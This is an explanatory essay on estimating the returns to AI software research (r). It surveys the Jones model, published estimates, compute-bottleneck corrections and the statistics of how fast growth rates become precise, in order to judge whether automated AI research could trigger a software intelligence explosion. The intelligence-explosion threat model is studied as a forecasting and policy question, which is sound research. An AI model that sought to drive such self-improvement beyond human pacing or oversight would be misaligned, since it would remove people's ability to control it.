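# How many more years of data would pin down the returns to AI software research?

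## What is being estimated, and what would count as pinning it down?

The returns to AI software research measure how much AI software improves when more research goes into it. Economists call this quantity r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the field's cumulative research input doubles. Efficiency doubles when a system needs half as much computing power as before to reach the same level of performance. Doubling research input therefore makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

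The value of r matters because AI companies are trying to hand AI research over to AI systems. Once those systems do all or nearly all of the work of improving AI software, better software lets the same computers run more copies of them, and the extra copies improve the software further. If this loop keeps itself accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest model, the loop speeds up if r is above one and dies down if r is below one, and published estimates fall on both sides. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said it studied the loop to help forecast whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) called for research to "approximately pin down" r. How many more years of data that would take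 depends a good deal on what "pin down" means.

### Why one is the threshold

Forethought explains the threshold with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware runs two systems. The easy ideas have now been used, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two systems write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four systems write in four and a half months. Each round, the number of systems doubles but the number of papers needed triples, so progress slows.

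If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the two systems finish the three papers in a month and a half. Each later doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two outcomes "fizzle" and "foom". The boundary between them is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 (log 2 divided by log 3) for the fizzle and about 1.7 (log 2 divided by log 1.5) for the foom.

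Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software and write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency, so the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much a larger staff speeds up progress at a given moment. When λ is below one, doubling the staff less than doubles the pace, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder ideas become to find as the technology advances. When β is positive, a higher A lowers the growth rate. The constant θ sets the overall pace and drops out of what follows.

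Suppose that efficiency and research input each grow at a constant rate, g_A for efficiency and g_R for research input. On such a steady growth path the growth rate on the left never changes, so A^(−β) and I^λ on the right must offset each other exactly. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating with respect to time, as Erdil and colleagues do, gives

0 = −β g_A + λ g_R, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_R.

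The formula is convenient because nobody can observe λ or β directly, but we can estimate both growth rates from benchmark results and staff lists. It assumes steady growth, and the ratio can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. For computer chess, Erdil and colleagues found that the ratio was almost three times as high as their more careful estimate.

Automated AI research changes one thing in the equation. With hardware fixed, the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the efficiency of the software they run on, so I = cA for some constant c. Putting that into the Jones model gives

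(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, every improvement lowers the growth rate. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. The same threshold applies when progress is random, at least in the model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where improvements of random size arrive at random times. In that model, an explosion is certain if r exceeds one and impossible otherwise, and randomness makes only its date uncertain.

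The ratio of the exponents determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from averages of earlier estimates. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the last, and if the first takes four and a half months, progress runs ten times faster after about a year and a half. Suppose instead that β = 1 and λ = 1.07, with the same first doubling time, an illustration that no source reports. Each doubling then takes 95% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes some 48 doublings, or about seven years. Progress with r barely above one would therefore look much like progress with r equal to one for quite a while.

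Taken literally, the model implies infinite progress by a finite date for any r above one. Chan and colleagues regard that as the point where the model stops applying, and add that r must eventually drop below one as software approaches computational and physical limits. Because r can change, the value that matters is the one around the time AI systems take over the research, and data from earlier years help estimate it only to the extent that r has not changed in between.

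### What the threshold takes for granted

Much depends on the step I = cA. It follows directly if A measures how efficiently a trained system runs, because greater efficiency allows more copies to run. But much of the existing data is about how efficiently developers can train a system. For that data, as Chan and colleagues point out, the step also requires the shakier assumption that gains in capability add to the effective workforce in the same proportion.

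The step also assumes that research requires only thinking, but experiments need computing power too. Epoch AI warned that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if software progress does little to reduce that need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if extra research labour is a poor enough substitute for computing power, progress accelerates only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the technology advances. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a milder case, in which labour can partly make up for missing computing power. In that case, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input must exceed one. The paper puts that share at about a third, so a measured r would have to exceed about three.

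*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds the condition that the range of research tasks AI can perform must also widen fast enough, because efficient AI researchers are of limited use if they cannot do some essential part of the job. In that model, r above one is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion. None of these objections changes how anyone would measure g_A and g_R, but they do affect what one can conclude from the resulting number. For a reader who accepts any of them, "above one" below means "above one, if the simple model holds".

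### A worked example

Tadepalli supplies a convenient pair of numbers. For g_A, Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and arrives at 0.92 per year. The main one tracks the fall in the computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. For g_R the baseline is 0.86 per year, which rests on the growth of staff at leading AI laboratories. Then

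r = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Both figures are log growth rates. A rate of 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, in a year, and a rate of 0.86 means that research input multiplies by about 2.4. The formula uses log rates because their ratio is the same over any period. The ratio of the ordinary percentage growth rates, 151% and 136%, is 1.11 over a year and would be different over six months or two years. Dividing 0.69 (the natural log of 2) by a log rate gives the doubling time, which is 9.0 months for efficiency and 9.7 months for research input. Each time research input doubles, efficiency therefore doubles 1.07 times, which makes it about 2.1 times as high, slightly more than the factor of two needed to sustain the pace.

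The estimate of r is only slightly above the threshold of 1. If research input had grown at 0.95 per year instead of 0.86, r would have been 0.97. Even with efficiency growth fixed at 0.92, Tadepalli's range for the growth rate of research input, g_R, of 0.64 to 1.15 gives values of r from 1.44 down to 0.80.

### Standard errors, intervals and power

The standard error measures how much an estimate of r would typically vary if the same process ran repeatedly with fresh noise. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.825. They obtained a standard error of 0.15 by refitting their model a hundred times to resampled data.

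If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For chess, Tadepalli calculates an interval of 0.53 to 1.12. The 95% means that intervals constructed this way contain the true value 95 times in 100, provided that the model is right and the data measure what they should. The chess interval contains the threshold of one, so the chess data don't settle whether r is above or below it, even though the central estimate is below.

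Because r is a ratio, it is often easier to work with the standard error of its natural logarithm, the log standard error. A log standard error of 0.1 means an error of roughly 10%. The 95% interval then runs from the estimate divided by 1.22 (e raised to the power 0.196) to the estimate multiplied by 1.22, so an estimate of 1.07 would have an interval from 0.88 to 1.30. On the log scale, 0.5 and 2 are equally far from one, as they should be for a ratio. Errors in the two growth rates are also easy to combine. If they are independent, their squares add, so an error of 10% in each produces an error of about 14% in r.

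Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Suppose, for illustration, that the true r is 1.07 and a study measures it with a log standard error of 0.035. Its 95% interval will lie wholly above one only if the estimate is about 1.07 or higher. That happens about half the time, so the power is about 50%. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, requires a log standard error of about 0.024. If the true r were 1.5, a log standard error of 0.145 would be enough for 80% power. The precision a study needs therefore depends heavily on how far r is from one, which nobody knows beforehand.

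### Three meanings of "pinned down"

People may want to estimate r precisely, say to within 10% either way, regardless of whether that range includes 1. A forecaster who needs to know how fast progress would accelerate, not just whether it would, has reason to want this.

Pinning down r could also mean reliably determining whether it is above or below one. This can be easier or harder than getting a narrow interval. An estimate of 1.5 with a log standard error of 0.15 has a wide 95% interval, from 1.1 to 2.0, but all of it is above one. An estimate of 1.02 with a log standard error of 0.05 has a much narrower interval, from 0.92 to 1.13, but it includes one, so it doesn't settle the question. If r were exactly one, no amount of data would place it on either side. Li and colleagues use this kind of test for a related problem, distinguishing steady growth from acceleration. They fix the acceptable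 error rate and ask for the smallest number of improvements an observer must see. Their observer sees every new idea when it arrives, though they acknowledge that real observers see manuscripts, experiments and model releases.

People may also want only enough confidence to change a decision. How much they need depends on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm a mistake would do. Chan and colleagues urge governments to require reports on the automation of AI research, develop ways of pacing it and draw up emergency plans. They want this work to begin now, while r is still uncertain, because it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. The current evidence is enough for them, but a government weighing whether to halt a company's automated research might want much more. If the estimate of r is 1.07 with a log standard error of 0.1, someone with no prior leaning either way would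 put the chance that r exceeds one at about 75%. That is plenty to justify a minor precaution but far short of the usual scientific standard.

The decision standard also affects what is worth measuring. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the exact rate of efficiency growth (g_A) would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 11% for the growth of research input. A policymaker who could fund only one new measurement would gain the most from a better estimate of g_A, even if the resulting interval still included one.

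The main standard here is whether the data can show which side of one r lies on, with 80% power to obtain a 95% interval entirely above or entirely below one. A standard based on a narrow interval would require an arbitrary choice of width, and one based on the confidence needed to justify a decision would vary between decision-makers.

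## How uncertain is the estimate today, and has it narrowed since 2022?

Most central estimates of r for AI software lie between about 1.1 and 1.9, and nearly all the ranges around them include 1. Their log standard errors are roughly 0.3 to 0.6, at least twice what a study would need to distinguish r from 1 with 80% power, even if the true r were 1.5. The evidence has not become noticeably more precise since 2022, although researchers have learned a good deal about AI software progress, much of it about what earlier studies left out.

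### What a single growth rate can reveal

Several of the estimates rest on a method that Erdil and colleagues developed for fields with very little data. They had 255 measurements of efficiency for chess but only one figure for computer vision, which was that the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure research input, they used OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, to count the people who had written papers on both computer vision and deep learning.

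Determining λ, β, θ and the size of the random fluctuations in progress takes at least four measurements, so one figure is not enough. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior describing how plausible each value is before seeing the data. They gave λ and β priors with a median of one and long tails, which implies a 90% prior range for r of 0.027 to 37.5. They then used a version of the Jones model in which progress fluctuates at random to calculate how likely the observed halving time would be under each combination of parameters. They gave more weight to combinations that made it more likely. The reweighted distribution for r had a median of 1.44 and a 90% range of 0.82 to 2.42.

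A single figure can narrow the range this much because an r of 0.05 or 30 would usually have produced far slower or faster progress than was observed from the same growth in authors. The method adds a measure of uncertainty but barely changes the central estimate, since dividing one growth rate by the other gives 1.45. The data hardly constrain λ and β separately. The 90% range for each covers a factor of about 20, compared with a factor of three for their ratio.

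For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the median was 1.58 and the 90% range was 0.46 to 3.67. In some fields the estimate depends more on the assumptions. For linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, the ratio of growth rates was 1.51 but the median was only 1.08.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that such ranges understate the uncertainty, and that with one data point nobody can check whether the model fits. For example, the calculation treats the nine-month halving time as exact, but Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated it in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), gave a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, as Tadepalli reports. A ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors grew at a log rate of about 0.64 per year. With that rate fixed, halving times of 25 and 4 months give values of r of 0.52 and 3.3. This is an illustration, not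 a published result, but it means that error in the halving time alone could produce a wider range than the published one.

Ho and Whitfill applied the same method in 2025, counting papers instead of authors. Tadepalli lists their results as 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The language-model range is a 90% range and is entirely above one, so it looks like the strongest published evidence that r is above one. The 95% range would be about 0.96 to 3.6, which includes one, if the distribution is a bell curve on the log scale.

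### Estimates that rest on judgement

In a March 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collect estimates of r for several kinds of software and argue that they are probably too low. The estimates mostly measure training efficiency, so they miss techniques that developers apply after training. Counting those techniques might double r. The estimates also miss much of the improvement in what AI systems can do, and counting that might double r again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4, but they don't give a probability for that range.

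Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Thomas Houlden, starts from the computer-vision figure of 1.4. It doubles that to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raises it to about 4 to account for improvements made after training. It then makes three reductions. The first, to 3, allows for a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. The second, to 1.7, allows for the loss of ideas that worked only because hardware kept growing. The third, to 1.2, allows for an expected worsening of returns by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits.

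Only the 1.4 comes from fitting a model to data on research effort and software progress. The doubling is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. After the remaining steps, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 gives about 1.5. So choosing between two weak pieces of evidence, at one step out of five, moves r from the threshold to well above it.

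Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, found by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three. They treat all values in that range as equally likely on a log scale, and values outside it as impossible. This puts about 58% of the probability above one.

Their 1.2 also measures a different quantity from the other figures. It is λ/β multiplied by the weight of labour, human or AI, in producing research, which they set at one half. Without that factor, their parameters (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25) give an r of 2.4. The 1.2 already accounts for a fixed supply of experimental computing power, while Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 does not.

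### Comparing the ranges

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 has a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew both growth rates at random 200,000 times, from distributions meant to span the published evidence, and took the middle 95% of the ratios. The table lists this range with the other estimates. Its last column gives each range as a log standard error. This conversion is illustrative and assumes a bell curve on the log scale for every estimate except Davidson and Houlden's, which has a flat distribution.

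| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | What the range means | Log standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 90%, Bayesian | 0.33 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 90%, Bayesian | 0.63 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several | – | 1–4 | Judgement, no stated probability | – |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Adjusted from computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Judgement, covers all the probability | 0.63 |
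| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 90%, Bayesian | 0.33 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 90%, Bayesian | 0.32 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 95%, simulated | 0.44 |

The most recent estimate is less precise than the oldest one for computer vision. Tadepalli's simulation includes error in the measured rate of efficiency growth, which the 2024 calculation leaves out, so the lower precision does not mean we know less than before.

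We also can't average the rows to get a more precise estimate, because they aren't independent. Erdil and colleagues' 1.44 and Davidson and Houlden's starting value of 1.4 both rely on the nine-month halving time for computer vision, which also has a one-sixth weight in Tadepalli's measure of efficiency growth. If that figure is wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### Four years of measuring efficiency growth

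Software efficiency has had more attention than research input, and there are now several estimates of it. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of nine months corresponds to a log growth rate, g_A, of 0.92 per year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The two central estimates are close, but the newer one has a much narrower interval, with a log standard error of about 0.29 compared with 0.47. Taken alone, the estimates up to 2024 would suggest that the uncertainty was narrowing steadily.

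The later estimates in the table below come from Tadepalli's survey of the evidence, except the last, which comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, February 2026). It gives a best guess that efficiency grows tenfold per year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The final column divides each central rate by Tadepalli's baseline for research input growth, 0.86 per year. This column is only an illustration, because the baseline describes AI laboratories since late 2022 and some of the efficiency data are much older.

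| Study | What becomes more efficient | g_A per year | Range for g_A | r if g_R is 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 0.33–2.08 (95%) | 1.07 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training of language models | 0.99 | 0.58–1.85 (95%) | 1.15 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | AI software as a whole | 1.27 | 0.67–3.61 (95%) | 1.48 |
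| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025 | Running trained models | 1.17 | 0.43–1.91 (90%) | 1.36 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All stages of training | 2.30 | 0.69–3.91 (80%, judgement) | 2.68 |

The range has therefore moved up and become wider. Ho's best guess of 2.30 is above 2.02, the top of Tadepalli's 95% range for efficiency growth. Part of the increase arises because the estimates from 2022 and 2024 leave out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Companies now put much more effort into those stages. Nobody outside the companies has enough data on the computing power used in post-training to work out a trend, so the broadest estimate also depends most on judgement.

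The estimates have also failed to converge because researchers found problems with the older ones. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Ho, a co-author, now calls that "clearly false" and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. At one-ninth the rate, the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, while the published interval ends at 14.3 months. That interval measured how well the data fitted the model, so it did not account for the possibility that the model's assumption was false.

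The data are also thin. To estimate progress, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and score on a common measure of capability. Companies often keep training compute secret, and models reach the maximum score on most tests within a few years. Researchers often choose a level of performance and fit a line through the few models that reached it with progressively less compute. Ho found that this occasionally produces estimates as absurd as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. The error bars on the estimates he collected for initial training run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year.

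### Gains that depend on scale

The finding that most complicates estimates of r came in 2025. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations. They compared the LSTM, a design common in the early 2010s, with the Transformer, the basis of today's language models, and found that the Transformer's efficiency advantage grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

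Tadepalli reports that the study, extrapolating to the largest training runs, accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed about 2.6. In log rates, the total gain is about 0.80 per year, and the part that does not depend on scale is only 0.09. With research input growing at 0.86, the total gives an r of 0.93 and the part that does not depend on scale gives 0.10.

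Which of these rates is relevant depends on what happens to hardware. Some of the measured progress came from applying old ideas to larger training runs, which required no new research. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware is fixed, so that source of progress would mostly disappear. But new ideas could still bring large gains at whatever scale the hardware allows, so 0.09 is better read as a pessimistic case than as the correct rate.

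One reason to doubt the finding is that the study extrapolated from experiments of at most 10^18 operations to 10^23, a hundred thousand times more. Another is that it left out improvements in training data and post-training, which Ho thinks account for a large part of progress. He points out that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains come from scale. If better data explains the improvement, r is hard to estimate for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that spending would arguably count as research input, but none of the estimates above include it.

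Tadepalli's baseline shows how much this one study matters. It gives a weight of one half to the estimate for running trained models and one sixth each to the computer-vision estimate, the 2024 language-model estimate and the rate of 0.09:

g_A = (1.17 ÷ 2) + (0.92 + 0.99 + 0.09) ÷ 6 = 0.92

Leaving out the 0.09, and keeping the other weights in proportion, raises g_A to 1.08 and r from 1.07 to 1.26. The range around Tadepalli's estimate does not reflect this disagreement. Its width is an average of the four studies' reported error margins, so it would be the same if their estimates agreed perfectly.

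### Where the uncertainty comes from

Tadepalli also worked out which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty about an explosion. In the model, an explosion occurs only if r > 1 and the range of research tasks that AI can do widens fast enough.

To estimate the second condition, Tadepalli used METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete half the time. That length has grown at a log rate of 1.93 per year since 2023, and software accounts for about 46% of the growth. Two further numbers convert this into a return on research. One, 1.31, describes how work is spread between shorter and longer tasks, and the other, 0.61, describes how easily one research task can substitute for another. The calculation is

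(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

This estimate is well above the threshold of one, but its 95% range is very wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations.

Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, which Tadepalli warns against reading as the probability of an explosion. Scoring each simulation as 1 for an explosion and 0 otherwise gives a variance of 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, which is almost as high as the variance of a yes-or-no outcome can be. Tadepalli then calculated how much of it would disappear, on average, if someone learned the exact value of one input, x:

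share removed = 1 − (average variance once x is known) ÷ (variance now)

This is the source of the 45% for efficiency growth mentioned earlier. Learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24% of the uncertainty. Removing the remaining 31% requires knowing both efficiency growth and the other inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 0.92 is fast enough only if research input grows more slowly than 0.92.

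Efficiency growth accounts for such a large share of the variance because the chance of an explosion depends heavily on it. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency growth was slowest, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one. Learning its exact value would still leave considerable doubt. Removing 45% of the variance leaves about 0.14, the same as for a forecast that gives an explosion an 84% or 16% chance.

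These shares depend on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and the range for research input may be too narrow because it is based on the leading laboratories. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% per year, a log rate of 0.21. Dividing 0.92 by 0.21 gives an r of 4.4. The laboratories use ideas from outside, so some outside researchers should count, but nobody knows how many. Widening the range to allow for this would give research input a larger share of the uncertainty.

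Another calibration from 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues), does not assume that AI already does all the research. It estimates how much a more capable model raises the productivity of AI research today, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a one-point rise in the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, is about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and rising. That puts the feedback below the threshold for now, but it does not show that r is below one, because AI systems that are too weak to sustain the loop today could be strong enough once they do all the research.

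### The correction for experiments

Computing power for experiments appears nowhere in Tadepalli's model, so it has no share in the breakdown. It could still change the answer more than anything that does. Ho and Whitfill's correction for it starts from research input that combines labour L and experimental computing power K:

research input = K^ε L^(1−ε)

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the weight of computing power. In an explosion, K is fixed and L grows in proportion to software efficiency A, so research input grows only as A^(1−ε). In the Jones model, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ(1−ε)−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if (1 − ε) × r is above one, which is the condition given earlier.

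In a competitive market, ε should equal the share of research spending that goes on computing power. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries gives a share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill also got about 75% when they counted only research staff and included their shares in the company. They settled on two thirds, which means dividing r by 3. Using 59% would mean dividing it by 2.4, and using 75% would mean dividing it by 4.

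Dividing by three lowers the estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Even the top of the language-model range falls from 3.21 to 1.07. This kind of error is systematic, meaning it comes from measuring the wrong thing or using the wrong model. More years of the same data would narrow the range around 1.89 but would not show whether the right number is 1.89 or 0.63.

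Forethought accepts that fixed hardware would lower r but thinks the effect is smaller. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large workforce of AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, catch errors before running them and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power. Eth and Davidson therefore only halved their range for r, from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

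Davidson and Houlden make a still smaller reduction for experiments, from 4 to 3. They argue in Forethought's August paper that the experiments that matter most are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of computing power, so laboratories have never been able to do more of them each year, but progress was fast anyway. This argument is reasonable, but if progress depends on a few very large experiments, extra researchers may have little to do while they wait for the results.

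The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Davidson and Houlden reduce r a second time, from 3 to 1.7, to account for fixed hardware. Their two reductions together divide r by about 2.4, which matches the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range. Their estimate of r stays above one mainly because they first raised it to 4 to account for better capabilities and post-training, which Ho and Whitfill did not do.

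Data on past spending have not settled how far labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution with two models. This elasticity is zero if research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, one in Ho and Whitfill's formula, and higher if either can easily replace the other. Counting all research computing power gave 2.58 (standard error 0.34), while counting experiments at the scale of the largest AI models gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is effectively zero. Each estimate looks fairly precise, but the gap between them is nearly eight times the larger standard error. A shortage of computing power would hardly matter under the first estimate, but under the second it would stop an intelligence explosion unless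 ideas became easier to find.

Faster software progress could offset the correction. Using Ho and Whitfill's figures, Tadepalli puts the growth of research input, including experimental computing power, at about 1.15 per year. Ho's best guess of tenfold annual growth in efficiency then gives an r of 2.0, and the correction divides this by three, to 0.67. To bring the corrected figure up to one, efficiency would have to grow about 32-fold per year, more than three times Ho's best guess but still inside his 80% range.

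## How fast does a growth rate become precise as years are added?

More years of data always help to pin down a steady growth rate, but how much they help depends on why the data are uneven. Doubling the length of the record cuts the error in the estimated rate by nearly two thirds if the unevenness comes from poor measurements, but by less than a third if research itself goes better in some years than in others. Systematic error stays the same size however long the record gets.

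The arithmetic is the same for efficiency growth (g_A) and research input growth (g_R). The examples use efficiency growth, which contributes more of the uncertainty about r.

### When the measurements are noisy

Suppose that software efficiency really does grow at a constant rate, so that its logarithm rises along a straight line. Each new AI model gives a reading of log efficiency that misses the line by a random amount with standard deviation σ (sigma), and one reading's error has no effect on the next. An analyst collects n evenly spaced readings a year for T years and fits a straight line through them. The slope of the line is the estimate of g_A, and its variance (the square of its standard error) is

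variance = σ² / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

Here t_i is the date of each reading and t̄ is the average date. There are nT readings, and when dates are spread evenly over T years, their average squared distance from the middle is T²/12. The sum is therefore about nT³/12, which gives

variance ≈ 12σ² / (nT³)

The standard error of a growth rate falls as T^(−3/2), where T is the number of years of data. More readings alone would reduce it as T^(−1/2). The rest of the gain comes from spreading the readings over a longer period, because an error of a given size in a reading tilts a long fitted line less than a short one.

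Suppose σ is 0.7, so that a typical reading is wrong by a factor of two, and there are four readings a year. The standard error of g_A is then 0.11 per year after five years and 0.04 after ten. Releasing four times as many models each year would halve both figures.

### When progress itself is uneven

If the measurements are perfect but progress is irregular, log efficiency rises each year by g_A plus a surprise with standard deviation s, and the surprise permanently changes the level of technology. For example, Erdil and colleagues point to a sudden jump in the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Later versions built on that gain, so it did not disappear the following year as a measurement error would.

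The obvious estimate of g_A in this case is the average yearly change. Suppose log efficiency is 0, 1.3, 1.7, 3.2 and 3.6 in five successive years. The changes are 1.3, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.4, and their average is 0.9. We can get the same average from the first and last figures alone, by dividing 3.6 by 4, because the three figures in between cancel out when the changes are added.

Over T years the total change contains T surprises, each with variance s². If they are independent, the variance of the total is Ts², and dividing the total by T to get a yearly rate divides the variance by T²:

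variance = s² / T

The standard error now falls only as T^(−1/2) and no longer depends on n. Monthly readings would split each year's change into twelve smaller ones that add up to the same total.

Financial economists have long faced the same problem, because share prices behave in much the same way. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, showed that the precision of an estimated average return depends only on the length of the period observed, however many observations it contains. Merton gives 0.10 and 0.04 as typical yearly values for the average log return and its variance. With those values, the 52 years of American data that Merton studied give a standard error of 0.028 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.15, so the highest plausible return is about three times the lowest.

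Frequent observations do help estimate how volatile stock returns are. Merton calculates that daily data determine the variance about nineteen times as precisely as yearly data over the same period. Similarly, if researchers could measure each AI model well, a large number of new models could soon let them estimate how uneven progress is, but they would remain nearly as unsure as before about its average pace.

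Standard software for fitting a straight line to such data assumes that errors do not carry over from one reading to the next. If they do, the standard error it reports is far too small. For a pure random walk (a running sum of independent random changes), the true error is about √(1.5nT) times the reported one, where nT is the number of readings. With 40 readings over ten years, the reported error is too small by a factor of nearly eight. With 160 readings over the same ten years, the factor is about fifteen, because the software treats the extra readings as new information about the trend.

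### What other technologies show

The best evidence on which kind of noise to expect comes from outside AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically clear rate. They then made forecasts as if from past years, estimating the trend from the previous five yearly changes and predicting costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

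Their model is the random walk just described. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, and the forecaster uses m of them to predict τ (tau) years ahead, the expected squared error is about

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future surprises, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate. That error has variance K²/m, by the same s²/T rule as before, and the forecast multiplies the error by the number of years ahead. For a ten-year forecast, the typical error is 5.5K when the growth rate is estimated from five yearly changes and 4.0K when it is estimated from sixteen.

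The forecast errors grew with τ about as the formula predicts, and they shrank with m as predicted up to about 16 years, the longest window tested in detail. But they were larger than predicted overall. Farmer and Lafond could match them only by letting surprises partly carry over from one year to the next, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. In their model, each year's change includes a fraction θ (theta) of the previous year's surprise, and a θ of 0.63 fitted well. They firmly rejected the version with no carry-over (θ = 0), which predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones.

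The sign of θ also helps show whether costs follow a straight line with noisy measurements. If they did, a reading that was too low one year would be followed by an apparent rebound, so successive changes would tend to go in opposite directions and θ would be −1. Farmer and Lafond set aside eight technologies with estimates of exactly 1 or −1, which they attributed to estimation problems. Among the other 45 technologies, 35 had a positive θ. Five of the eight they set aside were at −1, so a few of the series may be a straight line plus measurement noise, but most do not look like that.

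Runs of good and bad years raise the error but do not change the T^(−1/2) rule. With θ at 0.63, the variance of the total change over a long period is (1.63)²/(1 + 0.63²), or 1.9, times the variance implied by K alone. The s in the formula should therefore be about 1.38 times K.

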